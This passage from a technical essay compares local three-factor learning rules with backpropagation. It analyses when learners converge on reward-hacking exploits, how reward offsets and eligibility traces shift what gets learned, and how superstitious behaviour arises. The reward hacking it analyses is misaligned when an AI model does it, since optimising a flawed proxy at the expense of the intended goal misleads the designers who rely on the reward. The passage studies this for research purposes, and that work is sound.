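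By the theorem, if all weights share the same learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward. If the rates are positive but unequal, the average update still has a positive component along the gradient wherever the gradient is not zero.

The proof shows how a broadcast reward can train a hidden unit. A weight into unit i can affect the reward only through that unit's output, so the gradient for the weight is a sum over the unit's possible outputs. Each term is the expected reward given that output, times the rate at which the output's probability changes with the weight. Multiplying the received reward by e_ij gives a random sample of this sum. The output probabilities add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero, and subtracting the same baseline from the reward for every output does not change the gradient. The other units add noise to the sample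 but do not bias it.

Williams extended the theorem to networks with loops that receive one reward at the end of an episode. Each weight sums its values of e_ij during the episode and multiplies the total by the reward. Unlike an eligibility trace, this total doesn't fade. Senn and Pfister (2014), in *Reinforcement learning in cortical networks*, explain that a policy-gradient rule with a fading trace maximises discounted future reward, in which later rewards count for less, and that the fading rate sets the discount. A three-factor learner with a short trace may therefore have a different optimum from a backpropagation learner that weights all rewards in the episode equally.

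The theorem also requires that the environment draw its inputs and rewards from fixed distributions, and that each unit have access to the probability of its own output. Most importantly for premise 3, it describes only the average direction of a single update. Williams had no general proof that the weights would converge, and relied on simulations for evidence of where they ended up.

He also showed how to combine the rule with backpropagation. If only the output units are random, backpropagation can calculate e_ij for the hidden weights, and the learner multiplies it by the same r − b. Both methods then follow the gradient of expected reward on average, but the original rule uses noisy hidden units and the combined method does not. An experiment that compares them therefore changes the network as well as the update rule. The experimenter cannot avoid this by simply backpropagating through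 the noisy network, because for on/off units the slope of the reward with respect to a unit's output may give no information about its slope with respect to the unit's firing probability.

Neuroscientists have derived several spiking rules in this way, including R-max. Senn and Pfister describe a version that gets its randomness from transmitter release at single synapses. In *Code-specific policy gradient rules for spiking neurons*, Sprekeler, Hennequin and Gerstner derived one rule for rewards that depend only on the number of spikes and another for rewards that may depend on the entire spike train. They tested both on a task with 100 input neurons, two states and two actions, where each state had a different correct action. Their theory suggested that the spike-count rule would learn faster because it ignores irrelevant variation, but the two learning curves were very similar. By analogy,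 this suggests that rules with the same average gradient learn the same behaviour, but the evidence is weak because the task was easy and its reward was correctly specified.

Many local rules, including R-STDP without a suitable baseline, fall outside the theorem, so the argument does not apply to three-factor rules in general.

### Random weight changes and the smoothed reward

Weight perturbation also follows a gradient, though not quite the same one. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proved that weight perturbation is a form of REINFORCE in which the "action" is the choice of an entire set of weights. Zeroth-order optimization means improving a function by evaluating it at different points, without calculating derivatives.

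Let θ be the current weights and f(θ) the reward they earn. The learner tries x = θ + μu, where u is a vector of independent random numbers with variance 1 and μ sets the size of the perturbation. This amounts to a policy that draws x from a Gaussian distribution centred on θ. The slope of the log probability of x with respect to θ is (x − θ)/μ², or u/μ. Using f(θ) as the baseline, REINFORCE gives

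[f(θ + μu) − f(θ)] · u/μ

This is the standard zeroth-order estimate. Qiu and colleagues wrote the result for a loss to minimise, which only reverses the sign. They also showed that perturbations drawn from a sphere or along single coordinates give REINFORCE estimates up to a constant factor, which the learning rate can absorb.

However, the gradient is that of the average reward of the perturbed networks, not of f(θ), and this average can have a different optimum. Suppose an exploit earns 1.0 only if one weight stays within 0.1 of a particular value, and nearby values earn nothing, while the intended behaviour earns 0.6 over a wide range of values. If the perturbations have a standard deviation of 1, a network centred on the exploit has its weight in the narrow range about 8 percent of the time and earns 0.08 on average, so the average reward favours the intended behaviour. If the standard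 deviation is 0.01, the weight almost always stays in that range, and the average reward favours the exploit.

The mathematics therefore predicts that large random weight changes will select against exploits that need precise weights, but also against versions of the intended behaviour that need them. It also predicts that these changes will not protect against an exploit that works over a wide range of weights.

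### From a hackable reward to actual harm

By the definition of Skalse and colleagues, hackability depends only on rankings. They found that almost all pairs of rewards are hackable when all policies are allowed. This also holds when only policies that are close to optimal under the proxy are allowed, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

But a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-built wrong rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future definitions should weight each harmful change by how likely a learner is to come across it, which can depend on the learning rule.

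Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which reward errors cause harm during training. In their theoretical setting, a policy responds to one prompt by choosing from a finite list of outputs. Each output has a vector of features, a linear function of those features gives it a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training follows the exact policy gradient in infinitesimally small steps. If the feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the score of output y changes at the rate

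π(y) · [r_proxy(y) − V_proxy]

where π(y) is the current probability of the output and V_proxy is the current average proxy reward. A score rises if the output earns more than average, and it rises faster if the policy already produces that output often. For the exploit in the example with two actions, the formula gives p · 0.4(1 − p), the same as the average update of the single unit divided by η.

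The analysis divides reward errors into three groups:

- **Benign errors** have little effect on training. If an output's wrong proxy reward is lower than the initial average, the output generally does not gain probability. An error on an output that is very unlikely at the start also makes little difference.
- **Beneficial errors** speed up the rise in true reward. A proxy can do this by giving a low reward to a mediocre output that would otherwise attract the policy.
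- **Harmful errors** include the familiar case, in which a bad output gets the highest proxy reward. A bad output with a middling proxy reward can also do harm, by delaying progress towards a good one.

The result about unlikely outputs has a time limit. For policies trained on the true and proxy rewards to stay within a distance ε of each other until time T, it is enough that the outputs with wrong rewards have a combined initial probability of at most

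2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest reward error and B is the length of the longest feature vector. With Δ = B = T = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about one in a million, and it shrinks exponentially as training continues. So an exploit that is rare at the start may be harmless in a short training run but still dominate in a long one.

The main theorem compares two ways of training when the best output has a small initial probability q, a mediocre output is much more likely, and the remaining outputs are bad. Training on the true reward takes time of at least order q^(−14/13) to get close to the best result. Training on a proxy that gives the mediocre output the lowest reward takes at most order q^(−1). Under the true reward, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre output, where the gradient almost vanishes, so the difference grows without limit as q shrinks. Shang and colleagues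 illustrated this in simulations with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1.

The theorem holds for whichever reward the learner maximises, so it also applies to reward hacking. Suppose an exploit has the highest proxy reward but is rare at first, while the intended behaviour has the second-highest and is common. If the theorem's other conditions hold, the policy first settles on the intended behaviour and may stay there arbitrarily long before moving to the exploit. A designer who stopped watching during that period would conclude that the reward was safe.

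Language models showed a similar effect. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. They gave it either half the reward for each instruction it followed or the full reward only for following both. If one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. If the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked.

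They also used the theory to predict which of 13 learned reward models would train a language model best. Their measure usually did better than standard ranking accuracy, which is how often a reward model prefers the better answer. But its correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4, so the theory leaves out much of what matters in practice.

Shang and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers only single choices, linear softmax policies and exact gradients. More importantly for comparing learning rules, they varied the reward and the initial policy but always used some form of policy gradient. Their results are a good objection to the idea that a wrong ranking alone determines the harm, but not to the idea that an unbiased three-factor rule would behave like backpropagation. If the two rules start from the same policy and take small enough steps along the same average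 gradient, the same reward errors should be harmful, benign or beneficial for both.

### The same gradient with different endings

For the single unit, following the gradient eventually leads to the exploit. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that if two actions have different average rewards, the probability of choosing the one with the higher average is certain to approach 1, at any constant learning rate. The algorithm in the proof is equivalent to the one-unit rule with b = 0 and twice the learning rate. The result holds for any fixed baseline, because a fixed baseline shifts both rewards by the same amount. In the example, the exploit has the higher average proxy reward, so the true reward falls towards zero.

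The reason is that the updates shrink as the unit's choices become more predictable. When p is close to 0, choosing the intended action again barely changes w, so the unit never stops choosing the exploit altogether. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that with a constant step size the policy approaches the best one at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of choices. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee to policies whose actions share features, under certain conditions on the features and rewards.

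A small change to the rule removes this guarantee. Williams discusses a unit that adjusts its probability directly, by Δp = ρR(y − p), where ρ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The average change is 0.4ρp(1 − p), which still favours the exploit, but every intended action multiplies p by 1 − 0.6ρ. If ρ = 0.5 and p starts at 0.5, p falls to 0.35 after one intended action and to 0.245 after two. The chance that the unit picks the intended action every time is 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.755 × …, or about 13 percent, so at least that share of these learners would never try the exploit, even though the average update always favours it. Williams notes that a baseline between the two rewards removes the problem, because both choices then move the unit towards the action with the higher reward. Here that action is the exploit, so the baseline would also stop these learners from avoiding it by chance.

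Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, found the same kind of failure in the natural policy gradient, which rescales updates so they do not shrink as the policy becomes more certain. They simulated two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. In 100 runs at each of three increasing learning rates, 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs settled on the worse action. They proved that the ordinary policy gradient converges to the better action in this problem, but with a negative baseline it could still stay near the worse one for a long time.

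A second experiment by Chung and colleagues showed that noise alone was not the cause. They used three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a policy that initially chose the best action less than 1 percent of the time. They compared two baselines that gave the same update variance, one 0.5 above and the other 0.5 below the variance-minimising value. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some with the lower one settled on the second-best. A low baseline makes most choices reinforce themselves, so the policy can commit before it has tried the best action often enough. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise attributes the benefit of a good baseline to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance.

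These experiments used correct rewards, so they are evidence about reward hacking only by analogy. They refute the claim that learners with the same average gradient always reach the same optimum. But the differences came from the baseline and the scaling of the updates, and a backpropagation learner with the same settings would face the same risk. If an experiment gave the three-factor learner a running average of rewards as its baseline and the backpropagation learner a trained critic, researchers could therefore mistake the effect of the baseline for an effect of locality.

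Larger networks add local optima, which are policies that no small change improves. Williams reports simulations in which networks trained with REINFORCE tended to settle in these optima, and some of the more obvious reward functions had severe false maxima. Noise can affect which optimum a learner reaches, and in practice training often stops before the learner reaches any.

### The version that survives

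The argument holds if the three-factor rule and backpropagation follow the policy gradient of the same objective, and if the network, starting weights, exploration and baseline are also the same. With small steps, both learners should then follow nearly the same path to the same exploit. A local rule does not by itself prevent the exploit, because neither learner receives the true reward.

The two learners should also recover from the exploit at the same rate. Suppose the designer corrects the reward so that the exploit earns 0 and the intended action still earns 0.6. The single unit's average update becomes −0.6ηp(1 − p). This is −0.15η at p = 0.5 but only about −0.006η at p = 0.99, so a unit that almost always chooses the exploit begins to unlearn it about 25 times more slowly than one that chooses it half the time. Since backpropagation gives this unit the same updates, changing the learning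 rule would not speed up its recovery.

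## Learning that does not depend on reward, and why reward offsets matter

Many three-factor rules do not follow the policy gradient, even on average. In R-STDP, for example, part of the weight change depends on the overall amount of reward, regardless of which behaviour produced it. A designer can therefore spoil learning under such a rule by adding the same number to every reward, an error that leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged.

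### Two parts of the average weight change

Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2010), in *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, derived this result for a broad class of rules that change each weight at the end of a trial by

Δw = η · S · e

Here e is the eligibility trace and S is the success signal, usually the reward minus a baseline b. On any trial, S equals its long-run average plus a deviation, and so does e. Multiplying the two sums gives four terms. Two of them are an average times a single deviation, and they cancel out over many trials because deviations average to zero. That leaves

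mean(Δw) = η · [Cov(S, e) + mean(S) · mean(e)]

The covariance term is positive if the trace tends to be larger than usual on trials that go better than usual, so it picks out the activity that led to the reward. The other term, which Frémaux and colleagues call the unsupervised bias, would stay the same if an experimenter shuffled the rewards at random among the trials. It amounts to plain Hebbian learning, with the average success signal setting its speed and direction.

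This reward-independent term vanishes if the trace averages zero, as in R-max, or if the success signal averages zero, which requires subtracting the expected reward. Removing the term does not guarantee useful learning. Frémaux and colleagues point out that R-max with its sign reversed also lacks the term but minimises reward.

### The exploit with a constant added

Take the single unit that chooses the exploit (proxy reward 1.0) with probability p and the intended action (0.6) otherwise. Replace its unbiased trace, y − p, with the simplified R-STDP trace, e = y. The weight now changes only when the unit chooses the exploit, so

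mean(Δw) = ηp(1.0 − b)

The 0.6 for the intended action has dropped out. The unit can compare the two actions only if the baseline contains information about both. These are the two terms at p = 0.5, in units of η:

| Exploit's proxy reward | Baseline b | Covariance term | Reward-independent term | Total | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 (the average reward) | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | Grows |
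| 1.0 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 | Grows five times as fast |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | Fades, although it pays more |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | Grows, although it pays less |

Adding a constant to every reward has the same effect as lowering b by that constant. When the learner makes a single choice, a constant cannot change how the reward ranks any two policies. By the definition of Skalse and colleagues, a proxy reward that differs from the true reward only by a constant is therefore unhackable. For the unit with e = y and no baseline, though, subtracting 1.2 from every reward makes the exploit fade instead of grow. The same constant is therefore a misspecification under this rule and harmless under an unbiased policy gradient. (If the agent can make an episode longer or shorter, a constant paid at every step matters to any learner.)

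The direction of the effect depends on which actions the units fire for. If the unit fired for the intended action, then with b = 0 that action would become more likely and the exploit would disappear, even though the exploit earns more reward. With a separate unit for each action, both weights grow. If the probability of the exploit, p, depends on the difference between the two weights, then with b = 0 the exploit's weight grows faster on average only when 1.0 · p > 0.6 · (1 − p), or p > 0.375. Below that, the learner tends to drift towards the intended action. An unbiased learner would on average move towards the exploit from any starting point, so reward-independent learning can determine whether an exploit appears. This is a prediction from the equations, not an experimental result.

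### How small an offset stops learning

Frémaux and colleagues tested the theory on five simulated neurons that shared 50 inputs. The neurons received the same input spikes in each of 5,000 one-second trials, and the reward measured how closely their output matched target spike trains. Every synapse received the same success signal, which was the reward minus a running average of recent rewards, plus a constant offset.

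R-STDP learned the targets when the offset was zero, but an offset of about 25 percent of the success signal's standard deviation was enough to prevent learning. With an offset below about −40 percent, the network ended up worse than before training. R-max also did worse as the offset grew, but lowering the learning rate and training for 80,000 trials compensated. The same change did not restore learning in R-STDP, so the offset was consistently pushing it in the wrong direction, not just adding noise.

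The timing of the output showed that this push came from STDP itself. When the same input repeats, ordinary STDP makes neurons fire earlier and earlier. R-STDP neurons fired their first spike earlier than the target when the offset was positive and later when it was negative. R-max neurons showed no such shift. Changing the balance between strengthening and weakening in the STDP rule did not help, nor did making the weight changes depend on the current weight. The result was similar when the reward depended on the number of spikes instead of their timing.

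These simulations are direct evidence that an offset changes what a three-factor rule learns. They are evidence about reward hacking only by analogy, because the reward measured exactly what the experimenters wanted.

### One average for several tasks

When two tasks come in random order, a shared running average settles halfway between their average rewards. The task with the higher average reward at the time then has a positive offset, and the other has a negative one. In one of the simulations by Frémaux and colleagues, R-STDP improved on two patterns for about 4,000 trials, while the rewards for both happened to be similar. When those rewards diverged slightly, performance fell to its pre-training level and did not recover.

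With a separate running average for each pattern, R-STDP could learn at least 32 patterns at once, given 5,000 trials per pattern. With a single shared average and more than one pattern, it did worse than a network with equal, fixed weights. R-max learned several patterns without separate averages, but did better with them because they made its updates less variable.

The same held in a larger network, where 200 output neurons had to learn to trace two paths through three-dimensional space. R-max learned both paths without separate averages, but R-STDP failed without them unless the two tasks came in blocks of 500 trials. Training in blocks worked as well as separate averages because, within a block, a simple running average soon matches the current task.

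This suggests that a wrong reward can cause trouble under R-STDP that an unbiased rule would avoid. Suppose the unit with e = y makes its choice in two situations, A and B, and has a separate weight for each. The designer accidentally adds 0.5 to every reward in A. At p = 0.5, the average reward is 1.3 in A and 0.8 in B, so the shared average is 1.05. In units of η, the exploit's weight changes by 0.5 × (1.5 − 1.05) = +0.225 in A and by 0.5 × (1.0 − 1.05) = −0.025 in B. The exploit becomes more likely in A and less likely in B, although it earns 0.4 more than the intended action in both. An unbiased rule would change each weight by +0.1.

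The direction reverses in B because the shared average is higher than any reward in B. This makes the idea harder to apply to tasks with simple right-or-wrong feedback. In *Perceptual learning, roving and the unsupervised bias*, Herzog, Aberg and colleagues (2012) used the idea to explain why people fail to improve at certain visual tasks when similar ones are mixed during training. They proposed that the brain cannot estimate the expected reward separately for each similar task, but can do so for dissimilar tasks, which people do learn when mixed. But if every task gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the shared average always lies between the two, so in a model as simple as the single unit, right answers still gain strength and wrong ones lose it. The explanation would need a more complicated link between neurons and choices.

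R-STDP also cannot train the critic it depends on. It needs accurate expected rewards before it can learn reliably, so another rule has to learn them first. Temporal-difference learning is one candidate, because it corrects the critic using consistent prediction errors, which would disrupt R-STDP. R-max could train both the critic and the part of the network that chooses actions.

Engineers who use these rules must decide where to do the subtraction. Atwi and colleagues built it into the third factor of their humanoid controller. The chip in *Design and Development of a Neuromorphic Silicon Suite* (2026) instead gates each update with an external reward input. If that input is a raw reward that is never negative, the reward-independent term remains unless strengthening and weakening happen to balance.

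### When the reward-independent term is harmless or useful

The sensitivity of R-STDP depends on the task. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, simulated a learner that repeatedly chose between two options. Its plasticity rule could subtract the average reward, the average neural activity or both, and the remaining error was the product of the errors in the two subtractions. For example, subtracting 90 percent of each average leaves an error of 1 percent.

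When Loewenstein subtracted only 90 percent of one average and none of the other, the weights grew without limit. Adding a gentle decay that increased with weight size stopped the growth. Choices stayed close to those under the exact rule because they depended on the ratio of the two weights, and the unwanted growth affected both similarly. With a hard upper limit, both weights would reach it, and the learner would choose each option half the time regardless of the rewards. Imperfect subtraction also made the learner sensitive to any built-in preference for one option, which the exact rule would have corrected.

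Loewenstein argued that errors in the subtraction matter less when many combinations of weights solve a task. Choosing between two options is such a task, but reproducing a precise spike train probably has far fewer solutions. An offset could therefore wipe out behaviour that needs precise weights, whether it is intended or an exploit, and have little effect on behaviour that many weight settings produce.

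In some networks the reward-independent term even helps. *Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space* (Vasilaki, Frémaux and colleagues, 2009) simulated a rat searching for a hidden platform in a water maze. Cells encoding the rat's position sent signals to a ring of 360 action cells, each representing a direction of movement. Every 200 milliseconds the rat moved in the direction favoured by the most active action cells. It received a positive reward at the platform and a negative one for hitting a wall. One parameter shifted the learning rule gradually from a pure policy gradient to plain reward-modulated Hebbian learning.

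When connections among the action cells were weak or absent, every version of the rule learned the task within 20 trials. When the connections were strong, neighbouring cells became active as a tight group and the policy gradient failed. But versions with a large Hebbian component still learned within 20 trials, about as fast as real rats.

Vasilaki and colleagues give three reasons for the failure:

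- Learning within a few trials takes large steps, but the policy gradient is reliable only when small steps average out the noise. The busiest action cells fired about 16 spikes per decision, which made their traces especially noisy.
- The rule compares each cell's spikes with the number expected of that cell, whereas the choice of direction depends on how its firing compares with that of other cells. Suppose the cell for "right" fires nine times and the cell for "left" fires twice. The rat turns right and receives a reward. If nine spikes are fewer than expected for the first cell and two are more than expected for the second, the reward weakens "right" and strengthens "left".
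- Whole groups of cells determine the direction, so a single cell's trace may not match the choice that the group made.

A Hebbian trace is largest in the cells that fired most, and those cells determined the direction. This result limits the argument that learners with the same average gradient behave alike, which assumes small steps. If the experimenters had put the reward in the wrong place, the Hebbian version would presumably have gone there just as quickly, so the result is also evidence, by analogy, that a biased rule could find an exploit sooner than an unbiased one.

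### What happens when the reward stops

Frémaux and colleagues treat the reward-independent term mainly as an obstacle. Kerr and colleagues (2014), in *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning*, argue that the brain probably has such a term, since it receives a lot of information without reward. They looked for a rule that could keep firing rates stable without reward and still raise a neuron's rate when its firing led to reward.

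Ordinary R-STDP multiplies strengthening and weakening by the same reward signal, so if the two balance at the usual level of reward, they balance at every level. Kerr and colleagues instead gave each synapse separate traces for strengthening and weakening, and let reward affect each differently. They based this on experiments in which dopamine increased strengthening and turned weakening into strengthening. In their model, a reward raises a neuron's firing rate only if it boosts strengthening by a larger proportion than weakening. If it boosts weakening proportionally more, the rate falls and the reward acts as a punishment. The reinforcement also depends on the neuron firing irregularly.

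In one simulation, a neuron with 10,000 inputs earned reward for firing during the first 45 minutes and none for the next 45. With the new rule, its firing rate rose, levelled off, and returned to its starting rate once the rewards stopped. Monkeys in the corresponding experiments showed the same pattern. With R-max, the rate rose without levelling off and stayed high after the rewards stopped.

The difference affects how long an exploit lasts. Under R-max, withdrawing the reward stops reinforcing an exploit but does not undo it. A reward-independent pull towards a resting state would remove the exploit gradually. It would also remove the intended behaviour if that behaviour no longer earned reward, so a robot that kept learning on the job would need continued rewards to stay competent. Local rules share this property with backpropagation when engineers add weight decay, as many do. Weight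 decay steadily shrinks the weights, so it should have a similar effect if training continues after the reward stops.

Kerr and colleagues avoided the need for a critic by assuming that a dip below the usual dopamine level follows each burst, which keeps the average constant. When they dropped this assumption, the average reward signal rose with the rewarded neuron's firing. A neighbouring neuron then also fired more, although its activity did not affect the reward. If the rewards were too strong, the rewarded neuron's firing rate became unstable.

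### Reward shaping and weight normalization

In a recent experiment on handwritten digits, the benefit of leaving out negative updates depended on whether the weights were normalized. *Reward-Modulated Local Learning in Spiking Encoders* compares two versions of a local rule for the output weights of a spiking network. The "signed" version strengthens the correct digit's weights and weakens those of the competing digits, while the "positive-only" version leaves out the weakening. In half of the networks, normalization rescaled each digit's weights to a fixed total length after every pass through the data.

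| Dataset | Normalization | Signed | Positive-only | Effect of positive-only (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 8 × 8 digits | On | 84.44% | 91.70% | +7.25 |
| Small 8 × 8 digits | Off | 95.52% | 91.98% | −3.55 |
| MNIST | On | 79.28% | 84.60% | +5.32 |
| MNIST | Off | 85.03% | 84.60% | −0.44 |

One possible explanation, similar to the theory of Frémaux and colleagues, is that the signed updates for each digit cancel out on average once the network's predictions are about right. Positive-only updates are never negative, so the weights keep growing, and normalization removes that growth. However, this doesn't explain why the signed version did much worse with normalization than without it. The study attributes this mainly to the disruption from rescaling the weights so often. On MNIST, one poor run out of five, at 66 percent, accounts for much of the gap.

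The study is only weak evidence about reward misspecification. In it, "reward shaping" refers to whether updates can be negative, whereas in reinforcement learning the term usually means adding rewards that guide the agent. The rule also received the correct label for every image, so there was no proxy reward to exploit. The study still gives a reason to vary the normalization when testing a wrong reward under a local rule, because a change that helps with one normalization setting may hurt with the other.

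### Reward hacking or failed learning

The network in the simulations by Frémaux and colleagues lost the reward it was trained on, so it failed to learn and did not hack anything. Offsets do not always lead to that outcome, though. For the single unit with e = y, starting at p = 0.5, long training would have these results:

| Exploit's proxy reward | Baseline b | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Outcome |
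|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 → 1.0 | 0.3 → 0 | Reward hacking, faster than with an accurate baseline |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 → 0.6 | 0.3 → 0.6 | The unit abandons the exploit |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0 | Failed learning |

A designer who tracked only the true reward would see the same collapse in the first and last rows. Recording the proxy reward too would distinguish them, because it rises in one and falls in the other. Repeating the training with a different constant added to every reward would show whether the reward-independent term was involved. If the learner's long-run behaviour changes even with a small learning rate and enough trials, the cause cannot be the ranking of the two actions, because the constant doesn't change that ranking.

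In the middle row, the wrong baseline protects the true reward only because this unit fires for the exploit, so it isn't a reliable safety benefit. If the unit fired for the intended action, the same baseline would drive that action out even faster, by 0.6 per choice instead of 0.2.

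## Crediting recent actions, matching and superstitious behaviour

In the worked examples so far, the reward came immediately after a single choice. Real rewards often arrive after the learner has done several other things, and an action can change what later actions will earn. A three-factor rule with a short eligibility trace handles both situations badly, because it gives most credit to whatever happened just before the reward and little credit for an action's later effects.

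### What a fading trace credits

After d seconds, a trace with time constant τ has shrunk to exp(−d/τ) of its original size. Suppose a robot presses a button, and the press produces a reward three seconds later. Half a second before the reward, the robot also turns its head, which has no effect on anything. The two actions then receive this much credit:

| Time constant τ | Button press (3 s before the reward) | Head turn (0.5 s before) |
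|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.0000003 | 0.08 |
| 1 s | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 5 s | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 30 s | 0.90 | 0.98 |

On a single trial, the useless head turn always gets more credit than the press. With a long trace, the two get almost equal credit, but everything else the robot did in the past half minute gets credit too. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby that grasps its bottle only on the third attempt. If the trace lasts much longer than one attempt, the reward strengthens the two failed movements nearly as much as the successful one.

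Repetition can separate causes from coincidences. Izhikevich (2012) describes a simulated network of 1,000 neurons and 100,000 synapses in *Solving the distal reward problem through linkage of STDP and dopamine signaling*, a patent on work he published in 2007. He picked one synapse at random and set its weight to zero. Whenever its receiving neuron happened to fire within 10 milliseconds after its sending neuron, he released a pulse of simulated dopamine to the whole network one to three seconds later. The traces had a time constant of one second, and all the neurons kept firing during the delay. In 42 of 50 runs, the chosen synapse reached its maximum weight within an hour of simulated time, after about 40 rewards.

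Many other pairs of neurons fired together by chance just before each reward, and their synapses changed too. But they fired in random order, so strengthening and weakening mostly cancelled out. Izhikevich had also made the weakening part of the STDP rule 50 percent larger than the strengthening part, which kept the other synapses from growing. The method relies on sparse activity. The neurons fired about once a second, so random spikes rarely disturbed a trace before the reward arrived. Izhikevich believes the rule would fail if the rewarded pattern consisted of firing rates instead of precisely timed spikes.

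In another of Izhikevich's simulations, the network made response A if one group of neurons fired more spikes than a second group, and response B if the second fired more. At first the two responses were equally likely. When he rewarded A, with a delay of up to a second, its share rose to nearly 80 percent in under 100 trials. When he rewarded B instead, the network switched to B in fewer than 50 trials. Rewarding A also strengthened the connections to the neurons for B, though less, because some of those neurons had fired as well.

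These simulations are direct evidence that a broadcast rule can find the cause of a delayed reward. They apply to reward hacking only by analogy, but because the rewarded events were arbitrary, the rule should presumably find an exploit just as easily.

Delay can also reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose the intended action earns a reward of 1.0 after three seconds, and a shortcut earns 0.6 after half a second. If the trace has a time constant of one second, the intended action receives credit of 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.05 and the shortcut receives 0.6 × 0.61 = 0.36. The learner comes to prefer the shortcut even though its reward is correctly set lower. The intended action receives more credit only if the time constant is longer than about 4.9 seconds. By the same arithmetic, a short trace would protect against an exploit whose reward arrives late.

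A backpropagation learner that discounts later rewards equally steeply would also prefer the shortcut, so this preference is not specific to three-factor rules. Either learner could overcome the delay with a signal that predicts the reward. In Izhikevich's network, the dopamine response moved from the reward to a cue that came about a second earlier, and then to an even earlier cue.

### Dopamine after a chosen movement

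Credit also spreads to neighbouring actions in living animals. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) fitted mice with wireless motion sensors and let them move freely in an open box. An algorithm sorted each mouse's behaviour into about 35 types of movement. They picked one type as the target, and every time the mouse made that movement, light activated its dopamine neurons for 0.6 seconds, without the mouse having to approach or eat anything.

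The target movement and similar movements became more frequent after only 10 to 15 stimulations, although the similar ones almost never set off the light. Very different movements became rarer. Movements that the mice tended to make in the few seconds before the target also increased. The stimulation strengthened transitions between movements if they occurred during it or up to 1.2 seconds before it, but not afterwards. With further pairings, the mice gradually dropped the extra movements and concentrated on the target. When the researchers stimulated at random times but at the same average rate, the mice made a trained movement less often, and its frequency recovered once the pairing resumed.

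Tang and colleagues then delivered stimulation only after a mouse made two movements in sequence, allowing any delay and any other behaviour between them. Of 15 mice, 14 learned the sequence. Those that had originally made the two movements far apart in time took more sessions. Their performance tended to jump in sessions where the typical gap fell below two to four seconds, and they narrowed down the second movement before the first. If artificial learners with short traces behave similarly, an exploit that needs two widely separated steps should stay rare for a long time and then quickly become common. This prediction rests on analogy, because the experiment had no intended behaviour for the mice to neglect.

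Some biological learning credits activity that comes after the triggering event. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* (Cone and Shouval, 2021) models hippocampal experiments in which synapses changed even if they became active seconds after a plateau potential. In the model, the plateau starts a signal that takes time to fade, so later activity can still overlap with it. A third factor that lingers could therefore credit actions the learner took only after the reward.

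### Superstitious behaviour

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Six of eight birds developed distinct habits, such as turning in circles or thrusting their heads into a corner of the cage. Skinner called this superstition. He argued that the food strengthened whatever each bird happened to be doing when the food came, which made the bird more likely to be doing it the next time food came.

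Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and came to doubt this explanation. Most of their birds ended up pecking just before the food was due, although a different behaviour had coincided with the food more often at the start. This suggests that the birds fell back on behaviour typical of pigeons expecting food, and that accidental credit was not the main cause. The pigeon experiments are therefore weak evidence about eligibility traces.

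The equations predict superstition under some conditions. Suppose the single unit from the earlier examples receives a reward of 1 whichever action it takes. With no baseline and p = 0.5, the policy-gradient rule moves the weight by +0.5η after one action and by −0.5η after the other, so each action makes its own repetition more likely. The changes average zero, so the unit's preference wanders at random. But the updates shrink near the extremes, so the unit can spend a long time strongly preferring one of two equally good actions. A baseline of 1 removes the effect because every update is then zero. Backpropagation would give the same results.

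A more persistent kind of superstition can arise under R-STDP even if the baseline equals the average reward. Suppose the robot presses the button on half of its trials, and each press earns a reward of 1. It also turns its head on 80 percent of the trials with a press and 20 percent of those without, but the head turn earns nothing. With the simplified trace e = y, the covariance between trace and reward before fading is 0.25 for the press and 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the head turn. With a time constant of one second, fading reduces these to about 0.012 and 0.091, if a missing reward registers at the same moment as a delivered one would. The connections behind the head turn therefore grow about seven times as fast as those behind the press.

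R-max avoids this on average because its trace is unbiased. After a press, the neuron for the head turn has an 80 percent chance of firing. The trace is +0.2 if it fires and −0.8 if it doesn't, so the average trace is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A policy gradient computed by backpropagation is unbiased in the same way. This second kind of superstition therefore comes from a biased trace, not from locality.

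A superstition differs from reward hacking because it does not raise the proxy reward. It can still lower the true reward, for example if the robot knocks things over when it turns its head and the proxy doesn't measure the damage. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can prevent the behaviour and measure the proxy reward. The proxy reward will fall if the behaviour was reward hacking and stay the same if it was a superstition.

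### Choosing in proportion to income

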